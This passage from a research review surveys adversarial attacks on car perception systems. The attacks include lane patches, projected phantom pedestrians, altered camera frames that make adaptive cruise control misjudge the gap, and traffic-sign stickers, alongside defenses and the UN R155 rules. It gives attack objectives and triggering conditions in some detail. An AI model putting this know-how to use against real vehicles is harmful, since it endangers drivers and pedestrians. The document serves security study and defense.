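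The researchers attacked four types of detector with patches and drawn lines in 60 benchmark scenarios. An anchor-based detector had the highest accuracy without an attack, at 94%, and remained the most accurate under drawn lines (78%) and under patches computed without access to its internals (87%). A white-box patch, computed with that access, reduced its accuracy to 51%. When the researchers connected the detectors to openpilot's steering in simulated drives, the model that was most robust on the benchmark was the least robust. The anchor-based detector also did worst against drawn lines in their 2022 comparison.

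For example, under a patch that pulled to the left, a segmentation detector scored 79% and a curve-fitting detector scored 76%. But the first detector's lines bent heavily, while the second's stayed roughly parallel to the real lane, so the second would have kept the car straighter despite its slightly lower score.

Average accuracy can also understate the danger of natural hazards. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 94 simulated scenes with shadows, reflections, tire marks, road repairs and other features that can obscure or imitate lane lines. The average accuracy of the tested detectors fell by only 5.4%, and by 7.4% for shadows, the worst category. Yet in simulation, such scenes led openpilot and Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, to make wrong decisions that caused crashes. An average over thousands of images can hide a few seconds of consistent error, and a car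 running openpilot can leave its lane in less than one second.

Zhang and colleagues trained on difficult examples and improved robustness to lighting effects by 3.8%. None of these scenes involved an attacker, so a manufacturer has a safety reason to study misleading road surfaces even if it considers deliberate patches unlikely.

### When one network does the driving

End-to-end networks, like those in recent versions of openpilot, may be no harder to attack, even though they steer without the fitted lane lines that Sato and colleagues' patch distorted. The researchers optimized the patch to bend those lines only because openpilot's separate controller blocked the gradient between pixels and steering. Earlier attacks on end-to-end models had targeted the steering angle directly.

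Recent studies have found that errors accumulate in these models too. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack by a vehicle ahead with a display on its rear. The displayed images push the following car's steering to one side. By changing the images according to how the car responds, the attacker can lead it along a different route while it continues to drive smoothly.

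The team tested two end-to-end models, SimLingo and TCP, on 39 routes each. Both reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of them. SimLingo steered in the intended direction after only 73% of image changes and TCP after 79%, but a changing display can correct for a failed attempt to steer the car, whereas a fixed patch has to anticipate the car's movements. The attack succeeded on only 10 of the 13 longest routes, which had three intersections. Simulator crashes caused some of the failures.

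Sun and colleagues considered driverless vehicles, whose passengers may not know the way. The method is less of a threat in a Level 2 car, because the driver would have to overlook a wrong turn for it to work. The result still matters for driver assistance because it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control every frame.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, reached a similar conclusion by disturbing the camera images themselves. They simulated blur from sound waves that shake the camera's stabilizer, colored strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects. The two end-to-end models they tested, Transfuser and Interfuser, received a driving score:

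driving score = percentage of route completed × infraction penalty

The penalty starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When only one frame in 11 was blurred, or about two a second, Interfuser scored 70 and Transfuser scored 36, the score for completing the route but hitting two vehicles.

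The individual scores are unreliable because they come from one 1,130 m route. For example, Interfuser scored 100 under continuous interference of medium severity, higher than with no attack. But the collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss, and it weakens the simplest argument for adding sensors, because the driving failed even though the attacks affected only the cameras. Extra sensors help only if the software can recognize that the camera is wrong and drive without it. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's generally smaller losses to a separate safety controller that restricts its actions.

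They also trained a detector to recognize attacked images by checking for inconsistencies between overlapping views from three cameras, and between each view and its previous frame. On a route not used in training, it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks.

The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, even if the samples were independent. At 20 frames a second, that is about 120 false alarms an hour. Sahu and colleagues also trained the detector on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and they didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. Two methods trained only on normal images caught all the blur but none of the ghost objects.

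A dirty road patch would be particularly difficult for a detector of this kind because it is a real object on the road. It would appear in the correct place in every camera's image and move through successive frames just as genuine dirt does. Blur and interference, by contrast, corrupt the image after light has left the scene, so their effects can differ between cameras or from one frame to the next.

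## Attacks on collision avoidance: projected images and altered camera frames

Researchers have caused both kinds of error that collision avoidance can make. They triggered needless braking by showing the camera a picture, and they made a car fail to brake and hit the vehicle ahead by altering images inside its computer.

### A pedestrian made of light

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, use the word "phantom" for a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, hardware 2.5 and 3. They also tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car.

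On a closed road, the team projected an image of a pedestrian in front of the Tesla while its cruise control was set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and braked by itself to 14 mph. The attack worked on the complete system of a production car, although the speed was low and the car didn't stop. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that the Mobileye device, which can't brake, announced false road signs when the team projected them.

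The team then measured how briefly an image could appear and still be recognized. They placed a white screen 2 m in front of the Tesla and showed a stop sign for one to 24 frames of a 24-frame-per-second video. The car recognized every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

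Driver-assistance systems wait before reacting so that things like dirt on the lens don't trigger a response, as the security company Kaspersky explains in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*. The car keeps moving during the wait. At 60 km/h, it travels 2.1 m in 125 milliseconds and 6.9 m in 416 milliseconds.

In the last experiment, the team played an advertisement on a 42-inch television on a closed campus road, with a stop sign inserted in one corner for half a second. Autopilot, now running on hardware 3, stopped the car in the middle of the road. The television stood in for a hacked internet-connected billboard. The team didn't hack a real billboard or test a highway-sized one.

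### Why a flat picture is enough

If a detector's training images include many real pedestrians but no projections labelled as fake, training never penalizes the network for classifying a projection as a person. The projected figure has the outline, edges and colors that the network learned to associate with people. The team found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used research detector, also marked people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

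An attacker who projects an image onto the road doesn't need to calculate an adversarial pattern or know anything about the network. An ordinary picture works, and the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. A person uses context and depth to see at once that a glowing figure on the asphalt isn't a pedestrian, but training didn't require the detector to learn these cues.

Depth is also hard to judge from one frame, because a flat picture can send the same pattern of light to the camera as a solid object. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, exploit this with road art that looks like a vehicle from one particular viewpoint. Unlike a projection, paint works in daylight. For a camera at height H, an upright object of height h and width w at distance d corresponds to a painted shape with

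length = d × h ÷ (H − h)

width of the far edge = w × H ÷ (H − h)

With a camera 1.4 m above the road, an object 0.7 m high, 1.8 m wide and 8 m away becomes a shape 8 m long that widens to 3.6 m. The formula fails if the object is as tall as the camera is high, because the line of sight over its top never meets the road.

Shuvo and Hossain tested the art in the CARLA driving simulator, not with a real car. They chose its dimensions using one detector, then tried it on four others. At close range, starting between 6 and 9 m away depending on the detector, it fooled all four in every frame. Rain made the attack less effective.

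They argue that this leaves too little time for a safe maneuver. But there is no obstacle to avoid, so the danger depends on whether the car brakes. They measured only the detectors' output. At 50 mph, a car covers the last 8 m in 0.36 seconds, and the Tesla had to see a stop sign for longer than that to respond reliably. A system that needs as long might drive over the picture before reacting.

### Four checks on a road sign

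Nassi and colleagues also built a countermeasure called GhostBusters, which checks each road sign that a detector finds. It uses four small neural networks, each of which receives different information.

- The context network sees the area around the sign but not the sign itself, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A sign on a pole is plausible, but a sign in the middle of a tree isn't.
- The surface network sees the sign in full color and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
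- The light network sees only brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network sees how parts of the image move between frames. As the car moves, near and far parts of a real scene shift by different amounts.

A fifth network combines their results. The separation is meant to stop the system from relying too heavily on one clue, such as brightness, that an attacker could learn to control.

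Nassi and colleagues trained the system on night-time dashcam images of real signs and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. They report that it caught 99.4% of the projected signs at a threshold that rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Used with seven existing sign detectors, the system cut the attack's average success rate from about 90% to under 1%. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor.

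The team chose the threshold to avoid false rejections, so their absence offers limited reassurance. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the actual false rejection rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or about one sign in 1,700, at 95% confidence.

The result also applies only to projected signs at night. The test images didn't include a stop sign on a bright billboard, where the surface is smooth and no bricks show through. The depth check helps less with signs than it would with pedestrians, since real signs are flat too. The team did test the countermeasure against eight white-box attacks, and the combined system resisted them much better than any of its four networks did alone.

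### "Nothing of interest"

The researchers wrote to both companies between May and October 2019. Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The system had detected an image of a street sign, which the company considered good enough.

In Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, a reporter describes a call with Mobileye executives, who reserved "spoofing" for inputs that a human wouldn't recognize as an attack. By that definition, a road patch disguised as a repair would count, but a sign projected onto a tree wouldn't. The reporter objected that the camera had accepted a sign that no driver would, but added that a device that only gives warnings has little potential to cause harm.

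Tesla declined to comment on how a car behaves after "manual modifications to the internal configuration". The newsletter article *Phantom Menace* explains that Tesla was referring to an experimental stop-sign function that the researchers had enabled. The early stop-sign results are therefore weaker evidence of how customers' cars behave, but enabling that function doesn't explain why the car braked for a projected pedestrian.

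In 2020 Tesla told the team much the same thing it had told Keen Security Lab, that drivers must be attentive and ready to take over. This argument is less convincing for false braking, because the braking itself may be the driver's first sign of trouble. An attentive driver can cancel it, but only after the car has begun to slow in front of any traffic behind it.

### Making the car misjudge the gap

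Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite failure in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. Their attack makes the vehicle ahead seem farther away, so adaptive cruise control accelerates toward it. They presented the work at the AsiaCCS security conference in August 2025.

The attacker must be able to read and change the car's camera images while it is moving. Possible routes include a compromised software update, stolen login details or a device connected to the car's internal network. The team installed its attack as a malicious update to openpilot 0.8.9. It assumed the attacker had studied the software beforehand, which is easy with openpilot because its code is public.

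The attack waits for a moment when acceleration would be dangerous. The researchers identified such moments using systems-theoretic process analysis, the method Volpe had used to find unsafe steering commands. They rely on headway time:

headway time = gap ÷ the car's own speed

The attack starts when the headway is below a safe limit, typically 2 to 3 seconds, and the car is traveling faster than the vehicle ahead. At 60 mph, a 2-second limit equals a gap of 54 m.

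It then changes pixels within the outline of the vehicle ahead. Simply making the detector less sure that a vehicle is present wouldn't reliably change the car's speed, so the search works on the predicted distance instead. It looks for the change that minimizes

−(slope of the predicted gap over time) + λ × (size of the change)

When the car is closing in, the slope is negative. Raising it makes the gap seem to shrink more slowly, so the cruise control slows down too little or even accelerates. This objective avoids sudden jumps in the predicted distance, which might set off an alarm. The weight λ determines how strongly the search favors changes that are hard to see.

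Because openpilot processes 20 images a second, the attack has only 50 milliseconds for each one. It saves time by reusing the pattern from the previous image, moving and enlarging it as the vehicle ahead grows in the frame.

The team ran each version of the attack 1,000 times in CARLA. The car started at 60 mph, 75 m behind a slower vehicle, with no emergency braking and no driver to intervene.

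| How the pixels were changed | When the attack ran | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | At dangerous moments | 0.7% |
| Standard optimization, limited to five steps per image | At dangerous moments | 53.4% |
| The team's optimization | At random times | 3.5% |
| The team's optimization | At dangerous moments | 100% |

The figure for attacks at random times is low partly because those attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of starting at the right moment from the effect of continuing long enough.

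### When the brakes use the same images

Zhou and colleagues then added safety functions to the simulation, including openpilot's acceleration limit of 2 m/s² and a driver who braked 2.5 seconds after a warning or after noticing something wrong. They tested three arrangements for emergency braking.

| Emergency braking | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Uses a separate camera with unaltered images | 48.7% |
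| Uses the altered images | 82.6% |
| Switched off | 82.6% |

Emergency braking that used the altered images prevented no more collisions than having no emergency braking. The lane-departure warning in the openpilot trials had failed for the same reason.

Altering the car's commands was less effective than altering its images. When the team commanded extra acceleration and left the images alone, 81.9% of runs without emergency braking ended in a collision, compared with only 20.3% of runs with it. The braking system still had accurate information about the vehicle ahead.

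The 48.7% for a separate camera is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' braking rule. Under that rule, a car traveling at 60 mph begins braking when the time to collision falls below 9.6 seconds, which should leave ample room to avoid a slower vehicle. They attribute the collisions to gradual changes in the car's motion that delayed braking, but they don't explain how a system with accurate information could brake so late. The figure is therefore weak evidence about cars whose emergency braking has its own camera.

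It is also uncertain whether a real driver would react like the simulated one. By default, the simulated driver noticed altered images on openpilot's screen only if the average change exceeded 15%. When the team lowered that threshold to 1%, the attack's success rate fell from 82.6% to 20.4%. In a separate study, 30 people watched recordings on a screen in a parked car, and none said they would take over at the two least visible settings. But a real driver can also see the vehicle ahead getting closer through the windshield.

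The team also tested the attack on a real 2020 Lexus NX running openpilot. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another car, the altered images changed the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 m. In road tests, a copy of the network that received altered images overestimated the distance by an average of 15.3 m.

For a collision test, the researchers built a mock car from plastic pipe, attached a photograph of a car's rear, and pulled it with two remote-controlled robots. openpilot detected the mock car as a vehicle and, without the attack, followed it safely at about 5 mph. With the attack running and the cruise control set to 28 mph, the Lexus hit it.

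A warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds but early enough for full braking, which needs only about 0.6 seconds at that closing speed. A real car might have produced a stronger response, because plastic pipe reflects radar weakly. So did the cardboard boxes that failed to trigger the Camry's emergency braking in the openpilot trials. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many times they ran this test.

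### Inside the computer and in front of the lens

An attacker who changes the scene doesn't need to break into the car's systems or alter its software. The same projection or painted shape can affect every vulnerable car that passes. But the image must work under real viewing conditions, and other people can see it.

An attacker with access to the software avoids those limits and can change each frame individually, by amounts too small for people to notice. A malicious update could also reach a whole fleet at once. But the attacker must first get past the car's ordinary security, and could then interfere in other ways, as Keen Security Lab did when it steered a Tesla with a game controller. Zhou and colleagues' results show how much damage altered images could do after a break-in, but not how easy the break-in would be.

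An attacker also needs access to the computer to corrupt the network, though a hardware fault can corrupt it by chance. The bit flips that Zhao and colleagues studied act only through the network's predictions and do not directly alter the camera images or the final commands.

Signed updates and protected internal networks can keep attackers out of the car's computer, but they don't protect against projected images. A carmaker can counter those only by improving how the car interprets the scene, for instance with GhostBusters or a second sensor.

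### What radar can confirm

Radar did not prevent the Tesla in the first experiment from braking for a phantom, even though a projected pedestrian produces no radar echo. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car reacts to an obstacle that only the camera detects.

How much radar helps depends on the attack and on how the software combines the sensors' data. The table covers a car that brakes only when the camera and radar agree. Its entries are inferences from how the sensors work, since neither team tested such a rule against all four attacks.

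| Attack | What the radar detects | Likely effect of requiring agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | No obstacle | Prevents false braking |
| Vehicle painted on the road | No obstacle | Prevents false braking |
| Stop sign on a billboard | A solid billboard | Little, because radar can't read the sign |
| Altered images that exaggerate the gap | The vehicle at its true distance | May prevent needed braking, because the camera doesn't confirm the danger |

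Many systems don't require agreement and instead blend the two measurements. In simplified form:

combined gap = w × camera gap + (1 − w) × radar gap

Here w is the weight given to the camera. Suppose the true gap is 20 m, the radar measures it correctly and the camera reports 35 m. With equal weights, the combined gap is 27.5 m. Radar has halved the error, but the estimate is still 7.5 m too long, so the car's estimate of the danger is too low.

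Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations, where radar reduced the distance error but did not prevent collisions. They suggest that the Kalman filter used to combine the sensor data is partly responsible. The filter assumes that measurement errors are random and average out to zero, but the attack always shifts the measurements in the same direction, by amounts within the filter's tolerance.

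A direct comparison of the camera and radar distances should still reveal a 15 m disagreement, because automotive radar is much more precise than that. The software would then have to decide which sensor to trust, the difficulty Musk cited when Tesla dropped radar.

Requiring agreement has a cost even without an attacker. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 0.1% of them. A car that requires both misses

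1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%

Nassi made this point to WIRED, saying a system that ignores objects other sensors don't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, replied that lidar had solved the problem for truly autonomous cars, because it measures distance rather than interpreting an image. The researchers hadn't tested such cars. Zhou and colleagues consider lidar too expensive for Level 2 systems, and Tesla has since removed even the radar from its cars.

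The choice of rule also determines which attack is easier. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, an attacker needs to fool only one to cause false braking. If both must agree, false braking becomes harder to cause, but an attacker can prevent needed braking by fooling only one.

Customers push designers to suppress false braking because they experience it far more often than a prevented crash. WardsAuto's *Countering the ‘Phantom Braking’ Phenomenon* quotes a Tesla owner who reported dozens of unexplained braking events in 10,000 miles, several of which nearly led to rear-end collisions. That owner would see a software update that stopped the false braking as an obvious improvement, but could not tell whether it had also made the car slower to brake for a pedestrian.

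## Testing published attacks on cars on sale, 2025

Keen Security Lab tested its lane stickers on one Tesla model, and Sato and colleagues computed their road patch for one company's software. Such tests show that an attack can work, but not how many other cars it would fool. The broadest evidence is on traffic-sign recognition (TSR). In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent car models. They presented the results at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

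### Stickers, printed signs and tape

The best-known sign attack comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, that made a neural network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Their search looked for the change δ that minimized

λ × (size of δ) + printing error + average J

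Here J measures how far the network's output is from the one the attacker wants, and the average covers many views of the sign, some photographed and some generated by software. The network misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Eykholt's team had trained the network and knew its internals. The network was also a classifier, which only has to name a sign in an image already cropped to it. A car's software must first find the sign in the whole frame. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), argued that the attack failed at that step. Eykholt's team then extended its method to the YOLO detector.

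Two years later, engineers at the car-electronics supplier Harman attacked a production car without access to its software. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used their own networks to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs. They showed the signs on a television, filmed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at various angles, and classified the images with a different network. About 100 signs fooled that network from more than 90% of viewpoints. The team chose some of these by eye, printed them at full size and put them around a test track in the Negev desert.

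About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. That figure is high partly because the team had already discarded most of its candidate signs. The team also counted a sign as successful if it froze the recognition system, which lasted about a minute each time. The team tested a single unnamed model and recorded what the car recognized, not how it drove.

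In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make a 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera read it as 85 mph and begin to accelerate under cruise control. A newer Mobileye camera didn't make the mistake, so the test was evidence about only one generation of equipment.

### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

Few researchers went as far as McAfee in checking what the car did. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers containing 63 attacks and defenses for the AI in automated driving. Only 16 of the 63 (25.4%) had a system-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In comparable surveys of attacks on drones and on speech recognition, the shares were 100% and 94%.

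One reason for the difference is that a fully equipped automated test vehicle costs about $250,000. The survey lists only three works with system-level tests on real vehicles, two of which are the studies of the Tesla lane stickers and the projected pedestrian.

Shen and colleagues then showed why the omission matters. In a driving simulator, they tested three attacks that hide a stop sign, including the later version of Eykholt's stickers. The tests covered all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. All three attacks were very effective against the detector at close range, but two never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

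The results differed because of the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. The detector had already found the sign from farther away, and the tracker kept it on record for a while after the detector lost it. At 10 mph, the third attack hid the sign for enough frames that the tracker deleted it.

This result depends on the tracker's settings, which the team took from published recommendations, not from a production car. The simulator appears reasonably realistic. For one attack, its detection results had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from 20 real drives.

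Researchers have continued to test the model alone. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches, computed on an academic classifier, that are placed along the edge of a sign. Its physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from different distances and angles.

### Four car models on a parking-garage roof

Wang and colleagues, from the same University of California, Irvine group as several of the survey's authors, borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They don't say which four, but the cars come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

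The team tested hiding attacks, which aim to make the car miss a real sign. It chose the three that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP₂, in the version of Eykholt's sticker attack made for detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. None of their creators had released the code. This is common in the field, where Shen and colleagues had found code for only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences.

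Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks after consulting the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor reproduction of the attacks is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

To test black-box transfer, the team computed each of three attacks on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The attacks targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognized both signs, one recognized only stop signs, and two recognized only speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two source detectors, there were 30 combinations.

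The researchers drove toward each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, the cars recognized every sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
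| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognized both kinds of sign, and both worked in all three runs. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. The published transfer rates did not predict these results well. FTE had the highest rate and had worked on a commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four models, while RP₂, which had the lowest rate, worked on one of them in every run.

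### How far the result extends

Three runs per combination can show an overall pattern but are too few to measure how often an attack works in any one combination. Wang and colleagues write that they can't calculate statistical significance when all three runs agree. An attack that works on 63% of drives would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that works on only 37% would succeed three times in a row just as often. The evidence for low transfer overall is much stronger, because the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 attacked runs.

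The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are also based on different measures. Researchers in the original papers mostly counted the images in which an attack worked, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, so some of the difference would have appeared even if the cars had used the same networks as the papers.

The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023. It added up the sales of all five listed brands, although it tested only four, and assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system. Leaving out one brand lowers the figure to between about 19% and 30%, depending on the brand.

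The low transfer rate is a serious obstacle for an attacker without access to the target model, because a sticker pattern computed on a public detector will probably have no effect on a randomly chosen car. But an attacker can rent a car of a particular model, try several patterns in private and use whichever one works, much as Morgulis and colleagues filtered their signs. The average transfer rate therefore understates the risk to owners of the one vulnerable model.

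### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found a feature they call spatial memorization. Once a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has passed that position, however long this takes.

The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for 1 to 3 seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for no more than 3 seconds.

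Keeping detected signs in memory is useful to drivers. A new speed limit applies from the sign onward, so the cars displayed it only as they passed the sign. By then the sign is leaving the camera's view, and the display has to rely on an earlier detection. A stop sign should stay on the display until the driver has responded to it, even if a truck briefly blocks the camera's view.

The memory also makes hiding attacks less likely to succeed, because they fail if the car detects the sign even once as it approaches. This protection seems to be a side effect of designing the display for drivers, and nothing in the study suggests that manufacturers intended it as a defense.

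Wang and colleagues consider memorization a possible major reason for the low success rate, but it can't be the only one. In their tests, none of the six stop-sign attacks worked on the car that lost the sign from memory within 20 seconds, while two worked on a car that kept signs in memory. The commercial networks probably also differ from the public detectors in ways that limit how well the attacks transfer.

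### Why false signs are easier

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability p at each. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To create a false one, it has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

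With p = 0.9 and n = 20, an attack would hide a real sign on about 12% of approaches and create a false one on almost 100%. Even a poor attack with p = 0.1 would create a false sign on 88% of approaches, but it would almost never hide a real one.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version that takes account of distance and speed. They divide the detection distance d into k equal stretches and measure the attack's average success f in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorize a sign, then

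hiding success = f₁^m × f₂^m × … × f_k^m

false-sign success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^m × (1 − f₂)^m × … × (1 − f_k)^m

with m = d ÷ (k × v × t), the number of chances to memorize the sign in each stretch.

For example, suppose an attack hides a sign in none of the frames in one stretch and in all of the frames in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails because the car memorizes the sign in the stretch where it is visible. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign, with the same two success rates, always works because the car memorizes the false sign too.

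The team used these formulas to reassess the three hiding attacks on stop signs. It printed the signs, photographed them outdoors at up to 30 m and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The white-box results are for the detector the team used to compute each attack, and the transfer results are averages for six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box: average over frames | White-box: with memory | Transfer: average over frames | Transfer: with memory |
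|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, RP₂ hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 m but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 m, so the car would almost certainly have detected the sign at that closer range. SIB also has a version that creates false signs. Its estimated success rate with memory was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in the transfer test.

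Memory also changes which improvements to an attack are worthwhile. SIB nests one pattern inside another to make a false sign work both near and far. Adding this design to RP₂ raised its average success over frames by 22 percentage points. With memory taken into account, it raised success only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already had many chances to succeed once.

Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph in the parking-garage test for safety, which may have made the hiding attacks look less effective than they would be in normal traffic. Suppose a car approaches a sign over 30 m and needs half a second to memorize it, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time at each chance the car gets. At 30 mph, the car has about 4.5 chances, and by these formulas the attack hides the sign 62% of the time. At 5 mph, the car has about 27 chances, and the attack's success rate falls to 6%.

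The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Consecutive camera images are very similar, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next. If the result were the same at every chance, an attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would succeed on 90% of approaches, whether it hid a sign or created one. The two successful attacks on the cars suggest that results are strongly correlated. With 20 independent chances on each drive, an attack would need a success rate of about 99% at each one to have even odds of working on three drives in a row. The gap between hiding signs and creating false ones is therefore probably smaller than the formulas predict, though any gap would favor false signs.

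### False signs on two commercial cars

Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on their four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested them on two unnamed models, one or both of which may have been among those four. The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that resembled logos or street art but that detectors identified as road signs. The search rewarded images that a public detector recognized as the chosen sign and penalized those that looked like the sign to a second model. Without that penalty, the generator tended to include readable text such as "STOP".

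The team printed the pictures as 60 cm × 60 cm posters and placed them in front of the cars or to one side. They drove past each arrangement ten times, clearing the car's memory between runs. The displays showed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of the runs.

This is much higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, which is consistent with memorization. But Ma and colleagues used a new, stronger attack on different signs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. Their study also isn't an independent replication, because two of the researchers worked on the earlier one.

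Both commercial tests also checked only what the car displayed, so neither shows that an attack would change how the car drives. A driver can still see a stop sign under the stickers and would probably distrust a 5 km/h limit on a highway. The risk is greater in a car that adjusts its cruise-control speed to the signs it reads. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

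The posters were only partly inconspicuous. Of 121 people who viewed images online or in person, 21% thought the new attack showed a real sign, and 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life. Drivers might therefore notice a poster without realizing that their car would detect it as a sign.

Memory also makes it harder to defend against false signs, because the defense has to work every time, whereas a defense against hiding needs to reveal the real sign only once. If a false sign were detected 20 times on each approach, and a filter independently rejected each detection with 99% probability, at least one would still get through on 18% of approaches. A manufacturer could require several detections over a longer distance before the car memorizes a sign, but the car would then miss more real signs that trucks or trees partly hide.

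## Vehicle cybersecurity rules and the manipulated scene

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an approval authority must accept the car's protection against cyberattacks. Most such attacks involve breaking into the car's electronics. It is unclear whether the law also requires the maker to consider someone who alters a lane line or a road sign without touching the electronics.

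### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

The main legal text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), usually called R155. It applies to cars, trucks, buses and other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, which every modern car has.

An authority first assesses the carmaker. The carmaker must have a cyber security management system, a set of processes for finding, rating and treating risks from the start of development until the last car of that type is no longer in use. The carmaker must also watch for new attacks on cars already sold, respond "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

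The authority then assesses each vehicle type. The maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated high, so a threat that the maker rated low will probably get little outside scrutiny.

In the EU, R155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022. It extended to all new vehicles there on July 7, 2024, and to new types in Great Britain on June 1, 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. For types first approved before July 2024, a maker only had to show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development, if it could also show that it couldn't have developed the type under a certified management system.

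### Sensor input in the threat list

Annex 5 of R155 lists threats that every vehicle manufacturer must consider, and an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any of them. The threats fall into seven groups: back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses such as poor encryption. No entry mentions an altered road, sign or lane marking. These five entries come closest.

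| Entry | Threat | Mitigation in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages, such as false satellite-positioning signals | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
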